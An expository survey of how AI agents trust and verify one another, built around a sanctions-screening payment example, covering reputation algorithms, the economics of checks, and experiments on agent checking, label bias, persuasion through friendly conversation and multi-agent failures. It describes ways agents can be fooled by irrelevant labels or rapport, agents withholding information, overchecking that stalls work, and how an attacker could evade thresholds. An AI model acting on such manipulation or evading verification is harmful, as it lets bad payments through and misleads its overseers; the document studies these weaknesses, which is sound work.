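Even 20 real checks may show very little about an agent's reliability if violations are rare. Suppose 2% of payment orders would breach sanctions. A screening agent that marked every order "compliant" without looking at any list would still pass all 20 random checks about two times in three. The company would learn more by planting test orders that name sanctioned firms and counting the results separately.

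Jøsang and Ismail assume that no agent can change its identity, since a seller with a bad record could otherwise start again under a new name. When a company replaces the model behind its screening agent, the opposite happens, and the agent keeps a good record that no longer applies. Suppose the old model had 200 checked verdicts, all correct, and the new one gets five of its first ten wrong. The combined score is 206/212, or 0.972. With a new record, the score would be 0.5.

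The beta system can partly correct for this with a forgetting factor, which gives older outcomes less weight. With a factor of 0.9, each outcome counts for 90% as much as the one after it, and the score in this example falls to about 0.65. But the same factor limits the evidence to the equivalent of ten outcomes, so even a perfect partner cannot score above 11/12, or 0.917. A score with that ceiling is too coarse for sanctions screening, where an error rate of a fraction of a percent matters.

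An agent without enough experience of its own can use reports from others. Jøsang and Ismail discount these reports according to the reporter's own reputation. Suppose another firm reports 20 correct verdicts from the same screening agent, and the company has found five of that firm's earlier reports reliable and none unreliable. By their formula, the 20 successes count as about 3.7, which gives the screening agent a score of 0.82. If the company had never assessed any of the firm's reports, the formula would give the 20 successes no weight.

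### EigenTrust

EigenTrust extends borrowed experience to a whole network. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for file-sharing networks, in which anonymous users could spread fake files. It gives every peer, meaning every computer in the network, a single trust value based on its history of uploads. The calculation has four steps:

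1. Each peer counts its satisfactory downloads from every other peer and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones. Suppose peer A has a total of 6 for B and 2 for C.
2. The peer sets any negative totals to zero and divides each total by their sum. A's trust is then 0.75 in B and 0.25 in C. Because the values always add up to 1, a dishonest peer cannot give its accomplices unlimited trust.
3. To judge D, a peer it has never dealt with, A asks B and C and weights their answers by its trust in them. If B's trust in D is 0.4 and C's is 0.8, A's value for D is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.5.
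4. A repeats the calculation with the partners of its partners, and so on. If the network is well enough connected, the values settle, and every peer ends up with the same list. Mathematicians call this list the principal eigenvector of the table of trust values, hence the algorithm's name.

EigenTrust needs many agents that deal with one another, and each must be able to tell a good result from a bad one. Someone who downloads a fake song finds out when they play it. A payment agent that receives a false "compliant" from a screening agent would not notice the error and would record the result as satisfactory. If the payment agents of a hundred companies all did this, a careless screening agent could earn one of the highest trust values in the network. The reputation registries proposed for some agent protocols would depend on the same kind of feedback.

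The values are also only relative. A peer with a single partner gives it a trust of 1 whether the total behind that value is 2 or 2,000. A company could use EigenTrust to choose among several screening agents, but it could not work out an agent's error rate from the result. The algorithm also uses one value for two skills, supplying good files and rating other peers, so a peer that supplies good files automatically gains influence over the ratings of others.

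### When a check is worth its price

A payment agent that has just received "compliant" can accept the verdict or pay for a check. Let p be the chance that the verdict is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong verdict, d the chance that the check catches a wrong verdict, and c the cost of the check. If the agent accepts the verdict, its expected loss is pL. If it checks, it pays c for certain, and it still suffers the loss whenever the verdict is wrong and the check misses it. The expected cost of checking is therefore c + p(1 − d)L. This is less than pL when

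p × d × L > c

The agent should check when the chance of an error, times the chance of catching it, times the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of the check. This rule assumes that catching the error avoids the whole loss and that the check raises no false alarms.

In an illustrative version of the payment example, 200 of 10,000 payment orders (2%) are violations. The screening agent misses 10% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the clean payments, so it clears 20 violations and 9,310 clean payments. Of the 9,330 payments it marks "compliant", 20, or 0.21%, are violations. The value of p is this 0.21%, not the 10% miss rate, because the payment agent decides after seeing the verdict.

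If a violation costs the company $50,000, each cleared payment carries an expected loss of about $107. Suppose one outside firm offers a check that uses a different model and its own data and catches 90% of the violations that the screening agent missed. That check is worth about $96 per payment. Another firm's check uses the same model and list as the screening agent, so it makes many of the same mistakes. It catches only 40% of the missed violations, which makes it worth about $43 per payment. If each check costs $60, only the independent one is worth buying.

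| | Independent check | Check with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Share of missed violations caught | 90% | 40% |
| Violations stopped, out of 20 | 18 | 8 |
| Loss avoided | $900,000 | $400,000 |
| Cost of checking 9,330 payments | $559,800 | $559,800 |
| Net result | $340,200 gained | $159,800 lost |

An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the difference between the two checks. Of the 200 violations, the independent check could catch 18 of the 20 that the screening agent missed and 162 of the other 180. The check with shared blind spots could catch 8 of the 20 and 172 of the 180. Both would then catch 180 of 200, or 90%. To find d, the company has to test a check on the cases that the screening agent got wrong.

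The company can do better by checking only some payments. Suppose 933 of the cleared payments, one in ten, go to payees with transliterated names, and these include 15 of the 20 missed violations. The independent check is then worth about $723 for each payment to one of these payees and $27 for any other payment. Checking only the payments to payees with transliterated names costs about $56,000 and avoids an expected loss of $675,000. The net gain is about $619,000, compared with $340,000 from checking everything.

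If the company has no better estimate of p, it can use the beta score. After 20 checked successes, the estimated chance of an error is 1/22, and the independent check is worth about $2,045. A $60 check stops being worthwhile when the estimate falls below 0.13%, so the company would check every payment until about 750 in a row had been correct, at a cost of about $45,000. It might still stop too early. If the true error rate were 0.21%, there would be a better than one-in-five chance of finding no errors in 750 checks, and the company would stop checking even though it was still worthwhile.

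The rule applies to one payment at a time, so it leaves out the value of what the company learns from a check. A check that costs more than it saves today may still be worth making if it shows that the screening agent has got worse. Chu and Huang's benchmark accounts for this by applying the same kind of cost comparison across three decisions. But random checks reveal rare errors slowly. If the company checked one cleared payment in twenty, it would find only about one false clearance in every 10,000 orders.

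### Errors along a chain

A payment may pass through many agents before the money moves. One might read the invoice, another match it to a purchase order, and another look up who owns the payee. Suppose there are ten such steps, each is right 99% of the time, their errors are independent, and any single error spoils the result. The chance that all ten steps are right is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. For the whole chain to be right 99% of the time, each step would have to be right about 99.9% of the time.

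This figure changes if the agents' errors are correlated. The chain is right 99% of the time if all ten agents make their mistakes on the same 1% of payments, but only 90% of the time if no two agents ever err on the same payment. Shared errors therefore reduce the number of bad results when every step has to be right.

Shared errors have the opposite effect when one agent has to catch another's mistakes, as the two $60 checks show. If a final check caught 90% of the chain's errors and these were corrected, the chain's accuracy would rise from 90.4% to 99.0%. If the check caught only 40%, accuracy would rise to 94.3%. A company that uses one model for every step and for the final check may have fewer bad payments to find, but it will find a smaller share of them. The size of the effect depends on how much real models' errors overlap, which only experiments can establish.

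### Dishonest senders, unknown losses and other people's costs

The beta score and the checking rule both assume that errors occur with a certain probability, but a dishonest partner can choose when to be wrong. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by rating each other favourably and making honest sales. The buyer became suspicious just before the purchase.

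The beta system can give more weight to feedback on expensive transactions, which makes it harder to build a reputation on trivial sales. This does not stop a seller who sells several expensive items honestly before cheating, or an attacker who keeps the screening agent's record clean until the payment they are targeting.

Such an attacker can also exploit the checking rule. With the illustrative figures, the independent check is worth buying only if a violation would cost more than about $31,000. If the company's likely loss depends on the size of the payment, the payment agent will leave small payments unchecked. An attacker who knows this can split a large payment into small ones. Random checks on small payments would make this riskier for the attacker, even though the checks would not be worth buying under the one-step rule. eCampusOntario adds that trust is easier to attack the more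 similar it is across agents. If a hundred companies run the same payment agent with the same threshold, an attacker who discovers the threshold at one company can exploit it at all of them.

The loss may be unknown too. A sanctions violation could lead to a small fine, the closure of the company's bank accounts or a prosecution. To use the rule, the company only has to judge whether the loss would probably exceed $31,000, but that break-even point depends on p, which is also uncertain. An average also doesn't distinguish a loss that the company can absorb from one that would bankrupt it. To avoid bankruptcy, a cautious company would pay more than the rule allows. Marsh separates cases where an agent knows the probabilities from cases where it does not even know what could happen. For the latter, he suggests that the agent consider how far it can trust its own judgement in such situations,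 which is of little help to a payment agent with no record of similar decisions.

Finally, some of the costs fall on people outside the company. The screening agent wrongly blocks 490 clean payments, and those suppliers have to wait for their money. The second check could add to the delays by raising false alarms of its own. If it wrongly flagged 5% of the clean payments it examined, it would stop being worth $60 once each false alarm cost the company more than about $730. But the company's calculation leaves out any costs the delays impose on suppliers.

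The same is true of the harm that a sanctioned firm does with the money. Suppose a violation costs the company $25,000 in fines and does $200,000 of harm to others. The independent check is worth about $48 to the company, so the company will not pay $60 for it. The check is worth about $434 when everyone's losses are counted. A regulator could make the check worth buying for the company by raising the fine above about $31,000.

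## Experiments on how agents come to trust a partner

A company can work out when its payment agent should check the sanctions list itself, but the language model inside the agent may behave differently. It may keep checking a screening agent that has never been wrong, or accept a verdict because it carries a reassuring label. Since 2025, several groups have studied this by controlling how reliable a model's partner is, or appears to be, and recording what the model does.

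### A game in which checks cost coins

Yujiao Chen built the experiment in *Trust Between AI Agents* around an escape game for four agents, A, B, C and D. The team escapes when one agent submits the correct four-part password. Each agent receives an arithmetic puzzle whose answer is one part of the password. For the other three parts, it sees only which agents have endorsed an answer, not the answer itself. In each round, an agent has three options:

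- Pass.
- Verify: pay one of its four coins to see another agent's puzzle and solve it.
- Volunteer: submit a password put together from the endorsed answers. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer.

If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one surviving agent at random. An agent that escapes scores one point for each coin it has left, and an agent that dies scores nothing.

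A, B and C run on the model under test, while D follows a script that fixes in advance which games it gets wrong. D always holds the fourth puzzle, so paying to see that puzzle amounts to checking D. In the payment example, D would be the screening agent and the coin the cost of searching the sanctions list. The other agents never see D's mistakes directly, but they can infer one when another agent solves the fourth puzzle and gets a different answer, or when a volunteer dies.

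Some models check every partner a lot, whatever that partner has done, so Chen compares each model with a memoryless version of itself. The memoryless version reasons normally within a game but starts the next one with no record of the last. The ordinary version carries a running summary from game to game. If it checks less than the memoryless version when D has a good record, Chen counts the difference as trust.

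Chen tested six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table gives the average total number of checks that A, B and C made per game.

| Model | No history | D always correct | D wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
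| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

When teammate D was reliable, Opus 4.6 made 73% fewer checks with memory than without it, and GPT-5.1 made 85% fewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash made only 8% fewer and still checked its teammates almost six times a game.

The samples are small. Chen ran each model five times with a reliable D and ten times with each pattern of failures. Games within a run depend on one another because the agents remember them, so five runs give only five independent observations. The drops for the four larger models are probably too big to be chance. The result for GPT-5.4-mini is unclear because the paper's main results mark the drop from 1.94 to 1.15 as statistically significant, but the margin of error in its statistical appendix includes zero.

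### Trust in a partner or trust in the team

Chen defines trust as specific to a partner, but the totals in the table cover checks on the whole team, and most of those were on agents other than D. Without any history, GPT-5.1 aimed 7% of its checks at D, or about 0.2 per game, and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed 3%. Both models hardly checked D to begin with, so nearly all of their reduction came from checking A, B and C less. Opus 4.6 did check D less, going from about 1.2 checks per game to 0.2.

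The agents may have learned, correctly, that the whole team was reliable. One Opus agent explained that earlier games had established "a perfectly reliable coordination pattern". A payment agent that learned the same thing would relax its checks because the pipeline usually works, and it might not notice which agent made the pipeline reliable.

The models may also have learned that checks are expensive. Chen replies that a model that was only saving coins would check less regardless of D's record, whereas Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all checked more after D had failed once. But this reply does not work for Sonnet 4.6, which made 2.20 checks per game when D was always correct and 2.19 when D had failed in the first game.

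### Who gets checked after a failure

When D failed in the first game, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of their later checks at it. D's share of the checks rose from 7% in the memoryless version to 48% for GPT-5.1, and from 3% to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 aimed about a quarter of their checks at D, as an agent would if it spread its checks evenly over the four puzzles.

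Each pattern suits a different fault. If the screening agent has a bad search tool, a payment agent saves money by checking only that agent's verdicts. If several agents use the same outdated list, the payment agent will find more errors by checking all of them. Broad checking also protects an agent that has blamed the wrong partner. This can easily happen in a game where a wrong password kills the volunteer without showing which part was wrong.

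Chen also varied the timing of failures. Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57% of its later checks at D when D failed in games 1 and 2, but only 24% when D failed in games 1 and 5. For Opus 4.6, the shares were 53% and 37%. Suspicion based on the beta reputation score, which counts good and bad outcomes, would be almost the same in both cases. Over the games that Chen counts, D's score would average 0.58 with failures in games 1 and 2, and 0.61 with failures in games 1 and 5.

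Chen proposes that the models carry trust as a compressed story, in which two failures in a row add up to "D is unreliable" but two separate failures form a less clear pattern. However, when the pair comes early, D starts with nothing but failures, which could also explain the difference. A third schedule, in which D was correct for three games and then failed in games 4 and 5, helps separate the two explanations.

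If clustering caused the suspicion, this schedule should also have made the models target D more than the spread-out failures did. Sonnet 4.6 did so, with a share of 39%. Opus 4.6's share was only 27%, below its 37% for spread-out failures, although Chen writes that both clustered schedules kept targeting well above the spread-out one. Averaging may explain part of the shortfall, since three of the nine games took place before D had failed. In the last three games, Opus aimed 39% of its checks at D, compared with 55% when the two failures had come at the start. For Opus, early failure seems to matter at least as much as clustering.

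GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the opposite pattern. In the last three games, they targeted D more if it had failed after a good start (92% and 43%, respectively) than if it had failed at the start (82% and 21%). Each schedule had only ten runs, so these differences between models are only suggestive. A company whose screening agent had just recovered from an outage could not predict how quickly its payment agent would return to normal.

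### Whether constant checking is dangerous

Chen concludes that requiring agents to check one another as much as possible is not a safety policy. The main evidence is Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose agents made the most checks of any model (5.61 per game) in the runs where D sometimes failed. Only 43.8% of those agents survived, and 99% of the deaths occurred because nobody had volunteered. GPT-5.1's agents made 1.87 checks per game, and 84.4% of them survived.

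The rules of the game produce much of this result. An agent cannot verify and volunteer in the same round, and a life is lost in every round without a volunteer. Payments rarely work like that. A supplier paid a day late may charge interest, but the company may never recover money it sends to a sanctioned firm.

According to Chen, about 5% of GPT-5.1's agents died from submitting a wrong password, compared with about 0.6% of Flash's. By this measure Flash looks like the safest model in the experiment, but wrong actions were not the only danger.

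No run forced a model to check. Flash chose to check more than the others, but it is also a smaller model and may play badly for other reasons. To test compulsory checking, an experimenter would have to impose it on some runs of the same model and vary the penalty for delay. Chen limits the warning to situations in which inaction has negative consequences. The game illustrates how such situations could arise, but it cannot show how often they arise in real work.

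The scores don't show that forming trust raises them, either. With a reliable D, GPT-5.4-mini scored 3.44 coins per agent, more than Opus 4.6 (3.39) or Sonnet 4.6 (3.08), although it reduced its checks much less than either. It had checked little from the start, and the game rewards infrequent checking whatever the reason. Scores also depend on how often partners fail. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 3.79 with a reliable D but 1.92 when D failed in the first two games, while Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 3.08 to 2.71.

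### Reacting to evidence and relying well

A drop in checking shows that a model has responded to experience, but not that it now checks the right amount. Chen did not calculate the best number of checks, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.1's 0.42 per game is too few or too many. Chu and Huang did calculate the best choice at every step of their benchmark.

An agent has to complete three jobs. The first and third are in domain X and the second is in domain Y. For each job, it can delegate to a partner for free or pay for a backup that always succeeds. There is a 70% chance that the partner is good at X and succeeds nine times in ten. Otherwise it succeeds three times in ten. After the first job, there is a 40% chance that a software change replaces the partner's ability at X with a fresh fifty-fifty draw. Suppose the agent delegates the first job and the partner succeeds:

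1. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the partner is good at X rises from 70% to 87.5%.
2. The possible software change lowers it to 0.6 × 0.875 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 72.5%.
3. The partner's chance of success on the third job is therefore 0.9 × 0.725 + 0.3 × 0.275, or 73.5%.
4. A failure on that job costs 12, so delegating it has an expected cost of 12 × 0.265, or 3.18. The backup costs 3.50, so the agent should delegate.

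If the partner fails the first job, the same steps give an expected cost of 5.88, and the agent should buy the backup. The result of the second job should make no difference, because the partner's ability at Y is independent of its ability at X.

Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of histories to test separately whether a model reacts to evidence and whether it chooses well. The two histories in a pair differ in what the model has learned about the partner or in how the partner works. The best action differs between the two histories in 31 pairs and is the same in the other five. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly changed or kept its action in all 36 pairs, but it chose the best action in both histories in only 31 of the 36.

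In the contract scenario, for example, Sonnet 5 correctly chose stronger protection after a failure than after a success, but in both cases it chose more protection than was worth the cost. A payment agent would make the same mistake if it repeated the search after each correct verdict and hired an outside lawyer after each wrong one, when the company's costs justified accepting the verdict in the first case and repeating the search in the second.

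In the main test of 324 scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol did best, making all three choices correctly in 96.9% of them, and Qwen3.8 27B did worst, at 56.5%. Some of that gap is unrelated to trust, because the scoring program ended a scenario whenever it could not read a model's answer. As a result, Qwen never reached 98 of its decisions. Each unreadable answer can cut off at most two later decisions, so at least 49 of Qwen's 141 failed scenarios included one. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed every scenario but made all three choices correctly in only 58.3%, so its low score is better evidence of poor choices than Qwen's.

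### Checks that could not change the decision

In 74 of the scenarios, a model can pay to test one of two contributors before the work begins, and one of the two may later be replaced. Testing is worthwhile in 42 of these scenarios and a waste of money in the other 32. In those 32, the seven models bought 108 of a possible 224 tests. Sonnet 5 bought 29, Gemini 3.8 Flash bought 26, and GPT-5.6 Sol bought none.

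Of the 108 tests, 61 would have been worthless even if they had been free. A test has value only if some result would change what the agent does. Suppose company policy is to hold every payment above $1 million until a lawyer approves it. The payment agent could pay for a second sanctions search on such a payment and learn more about the screening agent, but it would still have to hold the payment. The one-step checking rule doesn't account for such cases, because it assumes that the agent will stop the payment if the check finds an error.

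The models used 107 of the 108 needless tests on the contributor who would not be replaced. This preference is reasonable, since information about a contributor who is staying remains useful for longer, but in those scenarios the information wasn't worth the fee.

Some models also skipped tests that were worth buying. Haiku 4.5 did so in 8 of the 42 scenarios and Qwen in 5. A company could not correct both errors by telling its agents to check more or to check less.

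### Learning from ordinary work

An agent can also learn about a partner by choosing how to divide the work. In one scenario from Chu and Huang, two advisers each propose a shipping route. Reserving both routes has an expected immediate cost of 1.837, compared with 1.860 for using only one. But if the agent reserves both, it learns only whether at least one route worked. Using a single route shows whether that adviser was right, which improves the next two decisions. Over all three rounds, the single route costs 8.681 and reserving both costs 9.282.

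In fifteen scenarios, the choice that looked cheapest at first was not the best one overall. GPT-5.6 Sol chose correctly in all 15, Sonnet 5 in one and Haiku 4.5 in none. Seven of these scenarios had a matching version in which the model could get the same kind of information by buying an explicit audit. Sonnet 5 bought the audit in all seven, but in the original versions it never chose the division of work that would have revealed that information.

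Sonnet 5 therefore bought too many tests in some scenarios and ignored cheaper evidence in others. This is a problem for any measure that infers trust from the number of checks, including Chen's. A payment agent may check a verdict because it doubts the screening agent, because it wants the information for later, or because it buys anything a prompt calls an audit.

Chu and Huang tested whether giving an agent exact probabilities improves its decisions. In 24 scenarios, they added the correct probability of each possible state of the partner to the prompt. When the runs with and without these probabilities reached the same point by the same route, Haiku 4.5 corrected six decisions but got five wrong that it had got right without them. GPT-6 Luna corrected four and introduced three new errors. Qwen went from 12 perfect scenarios to 20, mostly because more of its answers were readable. In the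 39 comparisons where both of its answers were valid, it improved on only two.

Knowing the screening agent's error rate is therefore not enough for some models, which still have to decide how to act on it. If the company already knows the error rates and costs, an ordinary program can calculate which payments to check, without involving the language model in the decision.

The benchmark shows less about trust between AI agents in particular. Each partner is a set of stated probabilities, and the scenarios describe many kinds of partner, including advisers and contractors who could be people. The models also faced each scenario only once, so the results do not show how much a model's choices vary between attempts.

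### Labels, motives and friendly conversation

A payment agent may also respond to features of a message that are unrelated to the sender's record. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Label Effects*, tested one such feature, the stated author. They took 150 health questions with answers by professionals, had GPT-4o write alternative answers, and labelled each answer "human-authored" or "AI-generated", whether or not that was true. Forty people without medical backgrounds each rated their trust in 12 answers on a five-point scale. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, did the same task.

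People rated answers with the human label 3.80 on average and answers with the AI label 3.67. All eight models also rated the same answers higher under the human label, and most of these differences were statistically significant. With the labels set aside, both people and models preferred the answers that GPT-4o had written. People rated those answers 3.85 and the others 3.62, a larger difference than the label produced, although the paper's text calls it smaller.

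Sun and colleagues also measured attention in several open models, which is how much each part of a text feeds into the model's next calculation. Relative to its length, the label received more attention than the answer did, and this imbalance was stronger for the human label. The researchers treat attention as a correlate of the ratings and do not claim that it caused them.

Favouring human authors can be reasonable. If human officers make fewer errors than the screening agent, a note that an officer approved the payment is useful evidence. In the experiment, however, the researchers assigned the labels regardless of who had written the answer, so the labels carried no information. A payment agent that responds to such labels would be easy to fool, because a screening agent can add "reviewed by a human officer" to any verdict. It is unclear how much harm this would do, since a difference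 of about a tenth of a point on a rating scale would change a decision only in a close case.

The effect may also depend on the task. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), source cues biased people's judgements of fallacious arguments more than language models' judgements. A reader can find a fallacy in the argument itself, but someone judging a health answer without knowing the medicine has little except the label to go on. A bare "compliant" is closer to the health answer, because the payment agent cannot judge it from the text.

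A sender's motives are often better evidence of its reliability than its label. A vendor that earns a fee for each payment it clears has a reason to clear doubtful ones, so a careful reader would discount its verdicts. In *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined whether models make this adjustment, as people do when they hear a sales pitch. They concluded that models have a basic sensitivity to others' motives but need to improve before they can apply it in new, real-world settings.

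According to AI Paper Notes' third-party summary of the study, the models' judgements had a correlation above 0.9 with the reference judgements in controlled tests, but below 0.2 for real sponsored content on YouTube. A prompt that drew attention to motives raised the second figure only to 0.31. In the payment example, a model might discount a vendor's verdict when a test question mentions the fee, but overlook the same fee in a forty-page contract.

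Friendly conversation made models easier to persuade in an experiment by Buyl and colleagues, even though it provided no evidence and the arguments stayed the same. A model first answered a question on its own. Its partner, a copy of the same model, then argued for a different answer. One of the scripted conversations that came before the argument was about a video game. The questions included 434 contentious yes-or-no questions and 1,225 comparisons between politicians.

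Telling a model that it was talking to another language model had a much weaker effect than describing a close relationship. The experiment did not measure whether the new answers were worse, since many of the questions have no agreed answer.

### Trust in words and in a model's internal activity

Buyl and colleagues found that a model's answers to their 18-item questionnaire about trust in a partner poorly predict its behaviour. After three rounds of friendly conversation, GPT-4o expressed much more faith in its partner. DeepSeek-V3 barely changed its questionnaire answers, but the same kind of conversation made it easier to persuade. In investment games with large budgets, the trust-building methods made DeepSeek-V3 invest less.

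The weak and negative correlations come from comparing 24 variations of the trust-building methods. For example, conversation combined with instructions describing a close relationship did the most for persuasion and the least for investment. A negative correlation here means that a method that raises one measure can lower another. Because the researchers averaged over the models before comparing methods, it does not mean that the individual agents reporting the most trust behave the least trustingly.

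Models can also describe trust between other parties. In an early pilot reported in *Can LLMs Reason About Trust?* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o read conversations between a professor and a prospective PhD student. It recognised that trust was strained after the student missed a second deadline, but it also attributed advice to the professor that he had not given. A payment agent could similarly write a sensible assessment of the screening agent based partly on events that never happened.

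*A closer look at how large language models trust humans* (2025) asked models to make decisions about people, such as how much money to lend them or how many hours of babysitting to give them. As with human decision-makers, descriptions of greater competence and integrity generally led to larger loans and more hours. The models' judgements were more extreme and more consistent than people's. The models also kept competence, benevolence and integrity more separate, as the textbook model of trust does, while people tended to merge the three into a general impression of a good person. The paper suggests that the models may be consistently mapping descriptive words to judgements, which need not resemble how people form beliefs about one another.

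Debnath and colleagues instead studied how GPT-J-6B represents trust internally. For each concept, they averaged the model's internal activity over 100 stories that showed it and subtracted the average over 100 stories that showed its opposite. The result is a direction in the model's internal space that represents the concept. They then measured how closely each direction matched the one for trust, on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical).

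Castelfranchi and Falcone's concepts had an average match of 0.73 and Marsh's 0.70, while the model of Mayer and colleagues came last of five, at 0.45. This ranking depends heavily on two of the model's concepts, benevolence (−0.14) and willingness to take a risk (−0.85). Without them, its average would be 0.72, about level with the top score.

The score for risk is strange, because the stories were meant to show someone taking a risk to help a colleague, which people normally associate with trust. GPT-J-6B may have responded more to the danger in the stories than to the willingness to face it. Results from one small model are weak evidence about how language models in general represent trust.

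### What each design can show

The studies differ in what stands in for the partner and in what the researchers recorded.

| Study | Partner | What varied | What the researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trust Between AI Agents* | A script, alongside copies of the model | When the partner failed | Paid checks |
| Chu and Huang | Stated probabilities | Record, costs and feedback | Distance from the best choice |
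| Buyl and colleagues | A copy of the same model | Conversation and instructions | Questionnaire answers, investments, changed answers |
| Sun and colleagues | The stated author of a text | The label | Trust ratings |
| Debnath and colleagues | None | Qualities shown in stories | Internal activity |

The label experiment gives the clearest evidence of cause because only one label changes, but a rating has no consequences for the model that gives it. Chen's game attaches a cost to each check and can show that a partner's record changes behaviour. Only Chu and Huang's benchmark can show that a choice was wrong, because the prompt contains every probability and cost. A payment agent would usually have to estimate those numbers from a short, incomplete record.

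A test closer to the payment example would combine these designs. Researchers would give a payment agent a real screening agent, a realistic set of orders and a paid search of the sanctions list. They would plant sanctioned firms in the orders, change the screening agent's error rate partway through without announcing it, and add irrelevant labels to some verdicts. They could then calculate the best checking policy and compare it with what the payment agent did.

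Such a test would also need a check that can fail, as it may when both agents run on the same model. In Chen's game, a script produces D's errors, and any capable model that pays for the puzzle can solve the arithmetic.

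## Experiments on how errors and false agreement spread between agents

A payment agent that checks the screening agent's work can still let a mistake through. It may fail to correct the mistake, make the same mistake itself, or abandon its own correct answer because other agents gave a different one. Researchers have measured each of these failures, mostly with multiple-choice questions because the right answers are known.

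### Mistakes that later agents leave uncorrected

In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) passed questions along a chain of three agents. A planner proposed an answer, an executor solved the question with the planner's answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result and gave the final answer. Barrak built eight chains from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, some with one model in all three roles and others with a mixture. Barrak then compared the answer at each stage with the correct one to see where each mistake entered and whether a later agent repaired it.

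Barrak reports repair rates of between 1.3% and 10%. These rates understate how well the later agents did because they are shares of all the questions, including the many that the planner had already answered correctly. The paper's tables allow a better measure for AGIEval, a set of 263 questions from exams such as the SAT. Across the eight chains, planners gave 377 wrong answers out of 2,104. Executors corrected 101 of these but changed 11 correct answers to wrong ones, which left 287 wrong. Critics then corrected 78 and made 19 correct answers wrong, which left 228. Each reviewing stage fixed about 27% of the wrong answers it received.

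As executor, Claude corrected about half of the wrong answers it received, Gemini about one in seven and GPT-4o about one in twelve, assuming each planner's mistakes were spread evenly over its chains. Barrak's own rate for Gemini in this role is lower than the one for GPT-4o, but Gemini received only about half as many wrong answers to correct.

All of these agents had the full question, so they could work out the answer again. A payment agent that receives only the word "compliant" can't do this, and would probably correct fewer mistakes unless it checked the sanctions list itself.

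Barrak also compared these chains with simpler ones, in which each agent passed on only the question and a one-letter answer. Structured handoffs with saved records raised accuracy in most chains. The largest gain was 36 points, for three Claude agents answering programming questions. Barrak credits the handoffs, but most of this gain probably came from the way the experiment prompted Claude or read its answers. The planner, which answers first, receives nothing from another agent, yet Claude's first answers in the structured chains were right 96% of the time, compared with 54% when Claude answered the same questions alone. On logic questions, where the planners' first answers were less accurate, the largest gain Barrak reports is about seven points.

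### Failures of coordination

An exam question gives every agent the same information, so it cannot show what happens when one agent withholds something important. Cemri and colleagues (2025) looked for such failures in traces, which are step-by-step records of what agents did, and classified what they found in the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST organises 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks into 14 types of failure, and a language model labelled the traces. The types fall into three groups: faulty system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification of the result.

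"Misalignment" has a broad meaning here. *ToMAS* (2026) describes it as a failure to track, interpret or respond correctly to another agent's role, knowledge or intentions, so two agents can be misaligned even if they share a goal. *LumiMAS* (2025) lists examples from the taxonomy, including withholding information, ignoring another agent's input and acting against one's own reasoning. For example, a screening agent withholds information if it notices a doubtful spelling but reports only "compliant".

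According to *ToMAS*, most of the failures that Cemri and colleagues found came from poor specification and coordination, not from weaknesses in the underlying models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied their taxonomy to its own agents and attributed 32.3% of failures to misalignment. That figure includes 6.8% for agents that went ahead without asking about an ambiguity and 1.9% for agents that ignored another agent's input. These shares depend on the systems and tasks studied, so they could be very different in a payment pipeline.

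A failure that appears in a trace also may not have caused the bad result. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, agents running on Gemini 3 Flash often repeated steps in both successful and failed runs (71% and 59%), but verification failures strongly predicted that a run would fail. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a later taxonomy, cannot distinguish these two kinds of failure because it examines only discussions that ended in a wrong answer.

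Parts of MAST also apply only to certain designs. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that Cemri and colleagues studied agents that shared a workspace and a coordinating program. Some of the failures they found, such as losing the conversation history, do not arise when each agent keeps its own history. If an outside vendor runs the screening agent, the company will probably see fewer of these failures but may face others, because the two agents answer to different principals.

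*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting pipeline in which later agents settled on a confident probability without checking whether earlier agents had found any substantial evidence. This is a single case, but the agent in the payment example would make the same error if it released money relying on a "compliant" result that followed a failed search.

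*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues as saying that more capable models will not be enough to remove such failures without better organisation. It proposes having several agents do the same work and accepting their consensus. This helps more when the agents make different mistakes.

### Models that share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models, using existing answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it took the questions that both had got wrong and counted how often they had chosen the same wrong answer.

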